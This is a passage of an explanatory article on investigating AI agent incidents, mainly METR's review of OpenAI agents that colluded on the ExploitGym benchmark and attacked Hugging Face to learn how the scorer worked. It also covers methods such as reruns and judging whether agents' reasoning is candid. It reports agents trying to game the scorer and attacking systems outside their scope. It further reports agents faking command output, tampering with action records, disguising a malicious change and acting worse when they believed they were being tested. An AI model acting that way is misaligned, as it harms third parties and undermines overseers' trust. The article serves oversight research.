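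Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The false instructions support this view for the early stages of each run, but much less for what Opus 4.7 did once it knew. The company is also judging its own models, and says it is discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

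METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 later joined the attack.

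Each agent had to obtain a flag by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited this way. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer instead. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

Part of the evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. METR had AI systems label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives.

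| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two motives, so the table can't show which one they acted on. The same problem arises with Larry, who wanted both a haircut and a cream soda. METR's AI systems also picked a main motive for each agent, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR says that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it did not inspect the labels in detail.

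The order of events provides better evidence. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, and most joined the attack about two days later. Since they could already produce the flags, wanting them can't have been a sufficient reason for attacking. This was in effect the behavioural test, because that result was fixed before they joined the attack.

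This does not exclude every kind of stealing. The agents believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. An agent that already had its flag might still have wanted another agent's solution, to make its own record look legitimate. That motive is less likely for the many agents that were confident their tasks had no solution.

The agents' belief about the scorer was false. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. They were still trying to defeat the check, even though it did not exist.

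Most of the agents probably did not aim to harm Hugging Face, but the harm was not accidental either. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Over 90% of the agents that had been exchanging messages beforehand quickly joined the attack.

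Some agents took particular harms into account. One declined to participate after judging the attack malicious. Another had the access to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risk, though it continued with the rest of the attack. A third asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner and dropped the idea when another agent objected. These refusals show that the agents could act on an objection, which makes it harder to explain the others' participation as a failure to notice that anything was wrong.

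METR also found agents risking failure on their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent that wanted only a high score for itself would have little reason to do this, unless it thought it had already lost its chance of one, as some did. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. They may therefore have helped out of a trained habit that carried over to requests from strangers.

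### Reruns, written reasoning and suspected tests

The most direct way to check an inferred motive is to rerun the agent under changed conditions. If we suspect the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, we could give them the scorer's source code beforehand and see how many still attack. If some do, we could also give them other agents' solutions, since agents with two motives, either of which is enough to make them attack, may stop only when we satisfy both.

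METR could not do this because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, and METR had no access to it. Whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances was also outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that a full METR investigation would cover this question and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and could take weeks or months.

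If a language model is still available, investigators can rerun its decisions, which they can't do with a human suspect. They can restore much of the model's situation from its transcript, restart it just before a decision, and change a single message. With Opus 4.7, they could add a sentence saying that the real company had not agreed to take part. If the model then usually stopped, it had probably continued the first time because it thought it had permission, but if it carried on, permission had made little difference.

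They would need many reruns. Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs, but if the runs were independent, a model that stopped half the time would also continue in all four in one of every 16 sets, on average.

Investigators can use the same method to test written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced a decision or justify one the model would have made anyway. Suppose they change the passage in which Mythos 5 concludes that the internet is simulated so that it concludes the internet is real. If the model still publishes the package, its belief in a simulation was not what allowed it to go ahead. If it stops, the belief probably mattered, although the model may also be reacting to text it would not have written itself.

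Some of an agent's written reasoning deserves more trust than the rest. A statement such as "this is outside the scope of my task" is unlikely to be an excuse, because it counts against the agent. A statement that the target must be simulated is less reliable, because it removes an objection to what the agent was already trying to do. In the Hugging Face case, many agents tried to tamper with the record of their actions, but METR saw no similar interest in altering their reasoning, and at least one agent doubted that anyone logged its reasoning. This is some reason to think the reasoning was candid. A model that expected investigators to read its reasoning would not deserve the same trust.

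Even when an agent's reasoning is candid, investigators can get a distorted account of it if they rely on another model to read the transcripts. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' motives look better than they were. In one case it did not say plainly that an agent had disguised a malicious change as routine diagnostics.

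The records of actions also had gaps. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked the output of a command. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

A further difficulty is that models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Li and colleagues found that current models can often tell evaluations from real use, and the usual worry is that a model will behave well because it thinks someone is watching. Mythos 5 instead behaved worse when it wrongly believed it was in a test, because it concluded that nobody would be hurt.

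A rerun in a sealed environment could therefore mislead investigators in either direction. If Mythos 5 published the package again, it might be willing to attack real systems, or it might have correctly recognised the simulation this time. If it refused, it might have good values, or it might suspect that investigators were testing its values. Making the environment more realistic has limited benefit, since the model mistook the real internet for a fake. Investigators also need to know the probability the model assigns to the target being real, and to compare runs in which that probability differs.
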